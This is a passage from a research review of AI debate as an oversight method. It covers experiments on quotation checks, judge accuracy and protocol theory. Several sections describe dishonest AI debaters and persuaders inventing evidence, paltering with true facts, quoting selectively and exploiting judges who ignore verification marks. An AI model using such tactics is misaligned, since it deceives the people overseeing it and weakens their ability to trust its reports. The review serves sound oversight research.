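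The later results count against the second explanation. Khan and colleagues found that judges were as accurate with static debates as with interactive ones, so debate can beat consultancy even when judges can't ask questions.

Evidence on how the number of rounds affects accuracy is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that language model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. Human judges may differ, since none of the 16 who answered a survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round. But judges in the two-turn study had already seen a rebuttal from each side, with no benefit.

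Skill at arguing certainly affects how much debate outperforms consultancy, as GPT-4's failure in 2023 showed. A lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the null results, because the professional writers produced good arguments.

Hiding the story is the most plausible of these changes. Crowdworkers who could skim the story were right 68% of the time unaided, while a judge in the hidden-passage setting starts close to chance and depends on the debaters for all information about the story. In the bounty-hunter example, a judge with five minutes could search the story for the word "bounty". If the story were hidden, the judge would need the honest debater to point out that the word never appears, and would have to decide whether to believe that claim. However, no experiment has hidden the story from some judges and shown it to others while keeping the debates the same.

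The studies also differ in what they compared debate with. The null studies compared it with snippets alone, while the positive studies compared it with a single debater plus quotations. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict. Two opposing arguments could be better than one misleading argument and still be no better than a good set of quotations without arguments. Nobody has tested that possibility with human judges in the hidden-passage setting, since Khan and colleagues tried quotations without arguments only on model judges.

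Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of open consultancy, in which people worked with a language model that was free to give the answer it thought best. None of the more elaborate protocols in those studies improved on it overall. The researchers also knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. If a model is right 95% of the time on its own, a debate that gets judges to 88% accuracy would make matters worse. But consultancy is meant to represent a worst case, in which nobody can assume that the model is trying to be right.

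### Why quotation can't take the credit

Access to verified quotations does not by itself explain why debate started to work in some of the four studies, because judges in the null studies also had quotations taken directly from the story. Those snippets were limited to 250 characters each, the same as the limit on quotation per turn in the study by Michael and colleagues.

The amount of genuine text quoted to judges cannot explain the ten-point gaps in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy. Human consultants quoted more than human debaters, but their judges were wrong more often.

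The increase in accuracy from the naive baseline to debate includes the effect of the quotations, but that effect cannot be separated from the rest of the increase. With the arguments alone, judges might have reached 85% or stayed near 60%. The risk of invented stories suggests a figure closer to 60%, but these experiments did not measure human judges' accuracy without quotations.

Only the single-turn study gave human judges the same questions with and without quotations. Their accuracy was about five points higher with quotations, which is evidence that well-chosen excerpts help. But those judges could read the whole story, and the excerpts mainly helped them find where to look. Quotations could have a much larger effect when the passage is hidden from judges, and this result can't be used to estimate how much larger.

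Measuring the effect of a citation requirement would take an experiment that randomly assigns debate sessions to two groups, one where debaters must quote and one where they need not. The story would stay hidden from the judges, and the questions, debaters and word limits would be the same in both groups. A third group could have quotations without any check that they are real, which would separate the value of quoting from the value of verification.

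No published study with human judges appears to have done this. The later ones vary other things:

- Carro and colleagues had people judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while consultancy made no significant difference.
- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise compares debate with consultancy, on claims about COVID-19, and reports a gain of 6.9 points for debate.
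- Liu and colleagues varied the debaters' rhetoric and kept the underlying facts of the detective story the same.

Of these studies, the one by Liu and colleagues comes closest in method to the missing experiment. They wrote one ordinary debate for each story, then had a model rewrite only one side's arguments and rebuttals in a manipulative style. Each of their 369 participants judged a single debate. The same procedure could produce two versions of a debate that differ only in whether the claims come with verified quotations. Detecting a difference in accuracy between 78% and 88% would take roughly 220 judges in each group if each judged one debate. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for their experiments, so recruiting enough judges is feasible.

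## The effect of quotations separated from the effect of arguments

The closest substitute for that missing experiment uses a language model as the judge. Khan and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what changes, on their debates about QuALITY stories. GPT-4-Turbo argued using only quotations from the story, only arguments in its own words, or both, as in the main experiments. They tested all three versions in debate and in consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo also as the judge.

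In both protocols, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. In the main experiments, which used both quotations and arguments, the same model was right 76% of the time when judging its own debates and 54% of the time in consultancies. The naive baseline was 48%, and a judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between them. Consultancy beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points even with both quotations and arguments, so arguments alone can hardly have helped the judge there.

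According to Khan and colleagues, this result occurs because a dishonest debater can lie more easily without quotations, and any free text added to quotations makes the wrong answer more persuasive. For instance, if the dishonest debater in the *Atom Mystery* debate could only have quoted, it could have shown the judge Eddie's speech but not claimed that he gave it on the hike.

A rule that allows only quotations restricts the honest debater too. No quotation can show that a story never mentions bounty hunters, or that a line the opponent relies on comes from a different scene. When Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of them. The model judge's results suggest that, on these questions at least, the restriction hurt dishonest debaters more.

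Removing the quotation tool in the ablation takes away both the quotations and the check on them, so the result can't show whether unchecked quotations would have helped. If the word limits stayed the same, a debate made only of quotations also had room for more of the story, and some of its advantage could come from that extra text rather than the absence of arguments.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiments, because they thought the combination would be more natural to read and closer to how people use language models. These are sensible reasons, and a debate without arguments would hardly test the idea of debate. But neither reason concerns accuracy, and keeping both made the model judge less accurate.

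### Whether people would respond the same way

Consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single expert who might be lying, raised human judges' accuracy 18 points above their naive baseline, compared with 6 points for GPT-4-Turbo. The comparison is rough because the human baseline came from different questions, but it suggests that misleading arguments reduce people's accuracy less. If so, quotations alone might have a smaller advantage with human judges, or none if people find a list of disconnected sentences hard to follow.

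GPT-4-Turbo also had weaknesses as a judge that people mostly didn't share. It sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 98% confident even though it had reversed itself. Letting judges question the debaters made models less accurate but didn't affect people's accuracy.

Results can also differ greatly between models. Dan Valentine, one of the researchers, wrote that debate helped a GPT-4-Turbo judge a lot, helped a Claude 2.1 judge only slightly, and had no clear effect for GPT-3.5. The ablation used only GPT-4-Turbo, which is now about three years old. Current models might be better both at discounting unsupported claims as judges and at making them as debaters.

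Parrish and colleagues' null results with human judges agree weakly with one part of the ablation, since adding arguments to snippets slightly lowered accuracy. But neither of their studies tested arguments without snippets.

### Arguments about something the judge can see

If arguments can mislead a judge who sees only excerpts, they might be less likely to mislead one who has all the relevant material. Elasky and Nakasako tested this with programming tasks and with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Strong models proposed solutions and argued for them, and weaker models judged whether each solution was correct. Unlike in most debate experiments, the debaters chose their own answers, and the judge could rule both answers right or both wrong. In another version, the judge saw the solutions without any arguments.

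The judges did as well or better without the arguments in nearly every condition. In one set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% when two consultants each defended a solution separately, and 90% when the same two models debated. Most of the harm came from cases in which both solutions were wrong. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two debaters confidently answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. In the QuALITY debates, one debater is always right, so the judge can't make this mistake.

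*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that arguments helped on code and logic tasks when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. Debate had no effect with two pairs of models. The judges in those pairs checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated its objections as testimony. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

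This distinction between a claim to check and testimony helps explain the ablation. A judge of code can work through the program to see whether an objection is right, but a judge who can't see the story can't check an argument that has no quotation, and can only treat it as testimony.

### A judge who can check a few claims

In April 2026, Marcellino measured how much a few queries to a checking model can hurt a judge's performance. The experiment used three invented continents, so the judges could not know the answers from their training. Each of the 106 questions required combining several facts from a continent's hidden description.

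One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer is that it strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The case for the wrong answer is that the Compact lost its tin supply and had to develop a costly substitute, while the Confederacy kept control of the mountain passes.

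Marcellino generated three debates per question, 318 in total, and gave the judges the same transcripts but varied how many factual queries they were allowed, so only their ability to check the arguments changed. The larger judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which also played the debaters, and the smaller was Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Queries allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
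|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Two queries raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 30 out of 318, which is far too large a change to be chance. The smaller judge's rose from 59 to 83, which is less certain, and its results with one or five queries could easily be noise. Treating the three debates on each question as independent makes all these differences look somewhat more certain than they are.

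The 0.0% error rate at 20 queries comes from 39 debates. A judge with a 1.9% error rate would get all 39 right nearly half the time, so the result does not show that 20 queries are better than none. The smaller judge ran out of room for text with that many queries.

Marcellino read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the checking model had answered "no" about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, as it did with the Directorate's penalty of iron.

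The other cause, trusting the dishonest debater because of a true but irrelevant fact, accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's cases. For example, a judge might ask whether the Confederacy kept control of the passes and learn that it did, but this doesn't settle whether it came out ahead.

A better checker could remove the misleading "no", which Marcellino saw as mostly a flaw in the experiment's design, but that might not remove the whole effect. If 40% of the larger judge's new errors remained, that judge would still be wrong about 5% of the time with two queries, compared with 1.9% with none. The smaller judge would benefit less.

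In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers seek grants, a collaborator of Marcellino's planned to repeat the experiment with a better checker, larger models and more persuasive debaters. The collaborator conceded that the most likely disappointing outcome was finding that the original design had caused the failures.

### A persuader who must be accurate

The nearest human evidence concerns a restriction on what a persuader may say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. They rated their belief again after the conversation, which typically lasted between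 five and six minutes.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In two of them, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers instead told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker with internet access scored the model's claims from 0 to 100, and the table lists those below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims, for / against |
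|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, with accuracy instruction | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. Instructing it to be accurate cut its success at promoting by roughly two-thirds and had no significant effect on its success at debunking. The instruction applied equally to both sides, but it mostly helped the side that was right because 91% of the theories were false.

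Some of this drop occurred because the model, when given the accuracy instruction, did not try to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in those conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's persuasive effect. These figures suggest that weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop and failures to argue for the rest, although the theories it argued for may have been easier to defend.

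This matters for debate because experimenters assign one side the wrong answer and need the debater to defend it. Khan and colleagues also had models that conceded when assigned the wrong answer, and they chose plausible wrong answers partly to reduce this. A judge looks more accurate when the dishonest side gives up, but that accuracy is weak evidence of how the judge would do against a debater that kept trying.

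Accurate claims still misled people. Among conversations under the new instruction, in the quarter with the highest accuracy scores, people's belief in the theory rose by an average of 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, omit context or place true claims side by side to imply something false.

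A fourth experiment also suggests that the number of falsehoods a model tells is a poor guide to how persuasive it will be. In it, four newer models had permission to invent evidence. When they argued for a theory, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok 4's and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's, yet Claude raised belief by at least as much as the others. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so people who talked to it believed them less afterward.

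The effect of the accuracy instruction is less certain because people were randomly assigned to hear a case for or against a theory, but not to a model that did or didn't have to be accurate. The third experiment was not preregistered, and its participants were recruited separately and were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. However, age did not reliably predict how easily the models persuaded people, and if the new participants were harder to persuade, debunking should have become much less effective too.

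People in the experiment heard from one model with no opponent, and the model did not have to quote from a fixed text, so the experiment tested neither debate nor citation. Nobody checked the model's claims during the conversation. The restriction therefore depended on the model obeying an instruction, which a debater trained to win might not do. The quotation check in the QuALITY debates works without the debater's cooperation.

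Everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory then talked to a second model, which had the transcript and rebutted the false claims. This model was the closest thing to an opponent in a debate. In the first experiment, the second conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than at the start. But they had also just read a notice that the first model might have lied to them, and judges of a debate don't get such a warning about only one side.

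### What each comparison isolates

| | Khan and colleagues | Marcellino | Costello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Whether debaters could quote, argue or do both | How many claims the judge could check | Whether the model had to be accurate |
| What stayed the same | The models that argued and judged | The debate transcripts | The model and the procedure, but not the group of participants |
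| Who judged | A language model | Two language models | People |
| Opponent | In debate only | Yes | No |
| Who checked the claims | A program, for every tagged quotation | A model, for claims the judge chose | Nobody during the conversation |

The results for arguments without verified evidence seem to conflict. Khan and colleagues found the lowest accuracy with such arguments, whereas Marcellino's larger judge was right 98% of the time without making any queries. The difference may lie in how the dishonest debaters behaved. In the blockade debate that Marcellino printed, the dishonest debater mostly accepted the other side's facts and disputed their importance, calling the iron output misleading and the lost tolls a temporary setback. When both sides agree on what the evidence is, a judge can see that one side's is better without reading the text. If the debater had invented a different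 history of the blockade, quotations would have been much more useful.

The wording of some answers may also have shown judges which one was correct. The correct answer about the blockade includes a specific percentage and a date, while the wrong one is vaguer. Marcellino did not measure how often a judge would be right without reading any debate (the naive baseline).

The results also appear to conflict on whether some verification is better than none. Quotations helped Khan and colleagues' judge, but one or two queries hurt Marcellino's. One reason could be who chooses what to verify. An honest debater who has read the story can pick the passage that matters most, while a judge who hasn't read it must guess which claim to ask about. A quotation also lets the judge read the original words and consider whether they are relevant, whereas a "yes" shows only that a statement is true. But Khan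 and colleagues did not vary the number of quotations, so a judge who saw only one or two might do worse than a judge who saw none.

Restricting a dishonest model to true statements worked better in the ablation than in the conversations about conspiracy theories, where the model could still raise belief with mostly accurate claims. A likely reason is that the model in the conversations could arrange its facts and add its own commentary. It also had no opponent, but that can't be the whole explanation, because quotations alone also made the judge more accurate in consultancy, where there is no opponent either. Debaters in ordinary citation-grounded debate have the same freedom as the model in the conversations, since they must quote real passages but can tell the judge what those passages mean.

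## Selective quotation and the opponent's reply

A debater can mislead a judge by choosing which genuine evidence the judge sees, without misquoting or misinterpreting anything. Irving and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a game in which each debater named an answer and could then only reveal pixels from an image.

### Choosing among true pixels

The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset for testing image recognition. Both debaters saw the digit, but the judge didn't. One debater named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. They couldn't lie about a pixel, and they could only reveal pixels that were part of a pen stroke.

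The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random stroke pixels. Given random pixels, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 85.2% of images with four and 88.9% with six, even though half the pixels came from a debater trying to mislead the judge. The test was also demanding, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

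However, these debaters had the advantage of testing moves on the judge before making them, which a debater facing a person can't do. A search program chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations, and it could use the judge's own network to see how each would turn out.

The honest debater did much worse when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. Any wrong guess by the judge then counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater won on only 59.7% of images when four pixels were revealed and 74.4% when six were. The liar could change the lie to suit the pixels already revealed, so the honest debater had no fixed claim to refute. Debates about QuALITY stories avoid this problem by fixing both answers at the start.

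Some lies worked well even with fixed claims, particularly passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because debaters could only reveal stroke pixels. Most of a 5 fits inside an 8, so its pixels are consistent with both digits. To prove the digit isn't an 8, the honest debater would have to show a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Quotations can't prove an absence either, as in the debate about bounty hunters.

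### Choosing among true sentences

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) applied the same restriction to text in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. Their agents could select sentences from a passage but couldn't write their own. Many passages came from RACE, a collection of English reading exams for Chinese students, in which each question has four plausible answers. Each agent had to support an assigned answer, right or wrong. People recruited online then answered the question after seeing just one sentence the agent had chosen.

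When the most persuasive agent chose a sentence to support the correct answer, 74.6% of people picked that answer, compared with 52.5% when they saw no sentence. When the agent supported a wrong answer, 31.1% picked it, compared with 15.8% with no sentence. A single genuine sentence therefore roughly doubled the chance that people would pick a particular wrong answer. Sentences chosen by human annotators were about as persuasive, with figures of 75.1% and 30.4%.

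In one dialogue from a second dataset, a man and a woman discuss how the world might change over the next 50 years. The man predicts computers that work like the human brain, then says it's only his "personal imagination". The question is whether they are talking about computers in the future, people's imagination or possible changes in the future. For each answer, an agent found a sentence in the dialogue that made a language model more than 99% confident in that answer, but only the answer about possible changes was correct.

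Perez and colleagues also tested showing the judge the sentences selected by all the agents together. On RACE, this meant about three sentences from an 18-sentence passage. With the best selection methods, people answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.3% when they read the full passage. They got 73.5% right with sentences that human annotators had selected without arguing for any answer, so several biased selections combined were about as useful as a neutral one.

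The evidence that competition itself helped is weaker. People reached 69.7% with sentences that simple software had picked for their similarity to the question, ignoring the answers, and some of the competing agents did worse. Each figure rests on 500 responses to 100 questions, so a gap of three or four points could be due to chance. Because each agent chose only one sentence, none could reply to another's choice.

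### What a judge can learn from an opponent's silence

The chance to reply matters even when the opponent doesn't use it. In the cat-and-dog game, where each debater can reveal only one pixel, suppose Alice claims a certain pixel is part of a cat's green eye. If the pixel is another colour, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he effectively admits she is right about the colour, and the judge can believe her without seeing the pixel.

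The same reasoning applies to quotations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge is initially 50% sure an answer is true. Debaters can find a passage that seems to support their answer for 95% of true answers and, because a long text contains so many passages, for 70% of false ones. After seeing such a passage, the judge should be $0.95/(0.95+0.70)$, or about 58%, sure of the answer. The passage may be genuine and relevant, but the judge has learned little from it, because debaters can find such passages for most false answers too.

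Now add an opponent who has read the same text. The opponent finds a convincing rebuttal 80% of the time against a false answer and 20% of the time against a true one. If the judge sees a supporting passage and no rebuttal, the probability that the answer is true is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.80}{0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.76}{0.90} \approx 84\%.$$

Most of the increase comes from the absence of a rebuttal, which is four times as likely if the answer is true as if it is false. A supporting passage is only 1.36 times as likely. If the opponent can find a rebuttal to only 40% of false answers, the absence of one is much weaker evidence, and the judge should be only about 64% sure that the answer is true.

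| Support found for a false answer | Rebuttal found against a false answer | Belief after support, no opponent | Belief after support, opponent silent | Belief after support and a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 58% | 84% | 25% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | 80% | 51% | 81% | 21% |

If dishonest debaters can find quotations to support 90% of false answers, a quotation alone is almost worthless as evidence, but it is still good evidence if a strong opponent leaves it unanswered.

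Suppose the judge accepts an answer whenever it seems more likely true than false. With the original rates, the judge would be right 62.5% of the time without an opponent, 81% with the strong opponent and 67% with the weak one.

The calculation assumes that, among true answers and among false answers, the chance of a rebuttal doesn't depend on whether the debater found support. This probably overstates how well debate works, because a false answer with a good supporting passage is likely to be harder to rebut. Suppose the opponent rebuts every false answer that lacks such a passage, but only 71% of those that have one. The opponent still rebuts 80% of false answers overall, but the probability that an answer with an unrebutted passage is true falls from 84% to 79%.

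The judge also has to consider how the debaters chose their evidence. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a mathematical model in which debaters can only reveal true facts, and the judge draws the correct conclusion from each fact as though nobody had selected it. In the *Atom Mystery* debate, such a judge would treat Eddie's speech about the reactor like a passage from a page opened at random, and would learn nothing from an opponent's silence.

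### Why judges chose the wrong answer

If this account is right, debate judges should err mainly when the honest debater misses the best reply, and consultancy judges should err mainly when nobody reveals the decisive passage. Two teams examined their judges' mistakes and found roughly this pattern.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories for every wrong verdict in their main experiment. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, one cause was the correct debater's poor choice of quotations. Often the story contained a line that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater didn't use it. Debaters also commonly repeated quotations from earlier rounds.

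In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none to find.

Consultancies also ended in wrong verdicts more often. Failure to extract evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 16% of all consultancies, while the correct debater's poor quotations contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8% of all debates.

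Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human debaters. In 46% of wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater failed to present important evidence, and in 52% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to extract it from a dishonest consultant. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes under each protocol, so relabelling three sessions would change either figure by about 12 points.

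Some of the judges' mistakes in that study happened because they never saw the opponent's reply or overlooked it. In 25% of the debates judged wrongly, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could answer the other. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, which would help with early stopping but not with missed arguments.

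Judges in their debates were right more often than judges in consultancies, even though they saw only 61% as much source text. This may be because they learned something from claims that the opponent left unchallenged, or because the opposing debater's explanations helped them learn more from each passage.

The error analyses are weaker evidence than their large percentages make them seem, because both teams labelled only debates that the judge got wrong. Honest debaters may have chosen poor quotations just as often in debates that the judge got right. The researchers also knew the correct answer, which makes a decisive passage easier to recognise. Many of the wrong verdicts had several causes, so a better quotation wouldn't always have changed the result.

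Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of skill more directly, making their experts more persuasive by generating more drafts of each argument and choosing the best. This raised the accuracy of language-model judges in debates and lowered it in consultancies. Better selection of evidence could explain both results, because it helps a dishonest consultant, who has no opponent, but in a debate it also helps the honest side reply. But the more persuasive drafts probably differed in other ways.

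### Where the reply fails

An opponent can reply with a quotation only if the text contains a relevant passage. In 14% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the correct answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. More skilled debaters might explain such answers better, but they couldn't settle the question with a quotation.

Other answers depend on more passages than the debate has room for. Kovařík and Carey prove that their simplified debates always reach the truth if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns. With one more fact, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Their example is a claim that is true only if every fact on a list holds. The honest debater has to reveal all of these facts to prove the claim, while the dishonest one only has to avoid revealing them.

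The judge is partly to blame for that failure. If any fact on the list were false, the debater arguing against the claim could reveal it in one turn and win. A judge who noticed that this debater never revealed a false fact would have good reason to believe the claim, but the judge in the model ignores how debaters choose what to reveal.

On some questions, silence wouldn't help even a judge who paid attention to it. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a long list of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single entry changes the answer, so no entry favours either side until the judge has seen all the others. If each entry is equally likely to be a one or a zero, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen the last entry.

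Evidence can also be spread so thinly that a short debate gives the wrong impression. Kovařík and Carey analyse the case in which each piece of evidence is independent of the others, given the true answer. The judge's final belief, measured in log-odds, is then

$$\text{prior} + \text{evidence shown for} - \text{evidence shown against}.$$

Each debater should therefore show its strongest passages first. Suppose 20 passages support the true answer, each doubling the odds in its favour, and three support the false answer, each multiplying the odds in its favour by eight. The whole text favours the true answer by 2,048 to 1. But if each debater can quote only three passages, the judge sees evidence that favours the false answer by 64 to 1, even though both debaters quoted honestly and chose their best passages. The judge would have to see ten quotations for the true answer before the evidence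 favoured it.

A dishonest debater can also use up the honest one's time. Kovařík and Carey describe misleading evidence that takes one turn to present and several to explain away, so the judge may run out of patience before the explanation is finished. In the debate about Tangier, for instance, attributing the narrator's line to Paul took only a couple of words, but properly correcting the misattribution would have taken several lines of quotation.

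The last statement in a debate is another weak point because nobody can answer it. In the *Atom Mystery* debate, debater B brought up Eddie's dream in the final round, when debater A could no longer point out that the dream had nothing to do with isotopes. Kovařík and Carey suggest repeating debates with the speaking order reversed. If the order makes a big difference, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth.

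The pixel game fits this rule. The honest debater won more often when it went second than when it went first, by about 3 percentage points if the liar had to name a digit in advance and by 14 to 17 points if it didn't. The judge was also much less accurate when the liar didn't have to name a digit.

### How little a judge has to inspect

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge who sees only a few passages can still correctly decide a question that depends on the whole text, at least with ideal debaters. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly. The judge can read bits from the transcript, which may contain lies, or from the original input, which neither debater can alter, so reading a bit of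 the input is like reading a verified quotation.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then reads the result Alice gave for it and the two values she calculated it from. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong too, so a perfect Bob can always find one. If all her steps are right, he can't. It takes $\log_2 s$ bits to identify one of $s$ steps, so the judge has to read at most

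$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this result to essentially every problem in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues showed debate could settle in principle. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They estimate that the judge must read around 20 bits of a million-bit input. That is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on every bit, and a computation with a trillion steps could require up to 43.

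Kovařík and Carey's judge must see a whole list to know whether it contains an odd number of ones because their debaters can only reveal entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let debaters make claims about entries that the judge never sees. Alice can state whether each half of the list contains an odd number of ones, then each quarter, and so on down to single entries. If her answer is wrong, Bob can point to a place where her statements contradict each other or don't match the list. For a list of a million entries, the judge would have to read fewer than 30 bits.

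The result is an argument against restricting debaters to quotations, even though GPT-4-Turbo judged QuALITY debates most accurately under that restriction. An honest debater who can only quote can't summarise parts of the text that would take too long to show.

The theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge checks the disputed step without error. The judge can check a step in a computation by looking up whether one bit follows from two others, but has to interpret a passage to decide whether it supports a claim, and may interpret it badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether debates between real language models need so little checking.

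Even when the judge's reading is limited, Alice's list of steps could be enormous, and Bob, her opponent, has to search it for the mistake. If he can't find it, he faces the problem of obfuscated arguments.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out when this search is manageable. In its main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so she falsely cites at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the ones she cites. If Bob checks one of her citations at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false one, and ten random checks would catch one about 94% of the time.

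Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single false citation would make her conclusion wrong, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol Li and colleagues propose, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks one of her supporting claims, and she has to defend it in the same way, until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

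The search gets harder with each level. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each of five levels, his chance of following the error all the way down is about one in a thousand. Repeating the debate a few thousand times would probably expose Alice. That is a lot of work, but far less than checking every claim, since the bottom level would hold about 9.5 billion claims if each claim rested on 99 others.

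*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presented an earlier protocol that covered the same class of problems but guaranteed honest results only on average across questions. Li and colleagues give a guarantee for each question. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

Li and colleagues' rule means that Alice can't win with some true claims, including one that exactly 50 out of 99 papers support. They consider this reasonable because human judgments about individual papers are too unreliable to establish such a narrow majority. The rule doesn't penalise arguments for using few sources. If Alice's case depends on one quotation, Bob has only one thing to check, but he can object if it needs all 50 of its quotations to be right.

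## How judges weigh quotations

A judge has to notice the relevant quotation among several hundred words of argument, check whether it is marked as verified, work out what it shows about the question, and weigh it against the other side's quotations. Judges can make a mistake at any of these steps even when every quotation is genuine, as in the *Atom Mystery* debate.

### What human judges relied on

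Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges during the trial runs before the main test. Sixteen of the 21 judges replied, and 13 of them (81%) said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. Three-quarters of the respondents found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

The survey answers are encouraging, because quotations are the only part of a transcript that the debaters didn't write. But the survey is small, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

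Some judges also overlooked or misread quotations. In their main test, Khan and colleagues found that inattention, which they defined as misreading the transcript or failing to notice key evidence, contributed to 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 11% of those in consultancies. Judges made fewer mistakes in debates overall, so this difference doesn't show that debates are harder to follow. Inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all debates and 2% of all consultancies.

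Nobody seems to have tested how much the green and yellow highlighting affects people. Khan and colleagues' list of causes of judges' errors doesn't include believing an unverified quotation from the dishonest side, but GPT-4-Turbo mostly quoted accurately, so the human judges had few chances to make that mistake. In 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge sided with the consultant without plausible evidence, which suggests that some people will accept a claim without a quotation.

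### Model judges and verification marks

The model judges in the same study had more trouble using the marks that showed whether a quotation was verified. With the first prompts, they believed unverified quotations as much as verified ones, even though the researchers had told them not to. A dishonest debater could therefore have invented a passage and been believed just as much after it failed the check.

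Khan and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt to explain the quotation system more explicitly, and added advice about it to the instructions for the reasoning the judge writes before its verdict. They then tested the old and new prompts on debates about 150 questions, keeping the quoted words the same but changing one debater's tags from verified to unverified, or removing the tags altogether.

With the old prompt, changing the verification marks on quotations had little effect on judges' accuracy. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were marked as unverified and low when the honest debater's were.

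The new prompt made the judge pay attention to the marks but didn't make it better at interpreting passages. The honest debater's quotations were still genuine in the altered transcripts, but the judge discounted them because they were falsely labeled. A judge like this is no more reliable than the program that checks the quotations.

### Newer model judges

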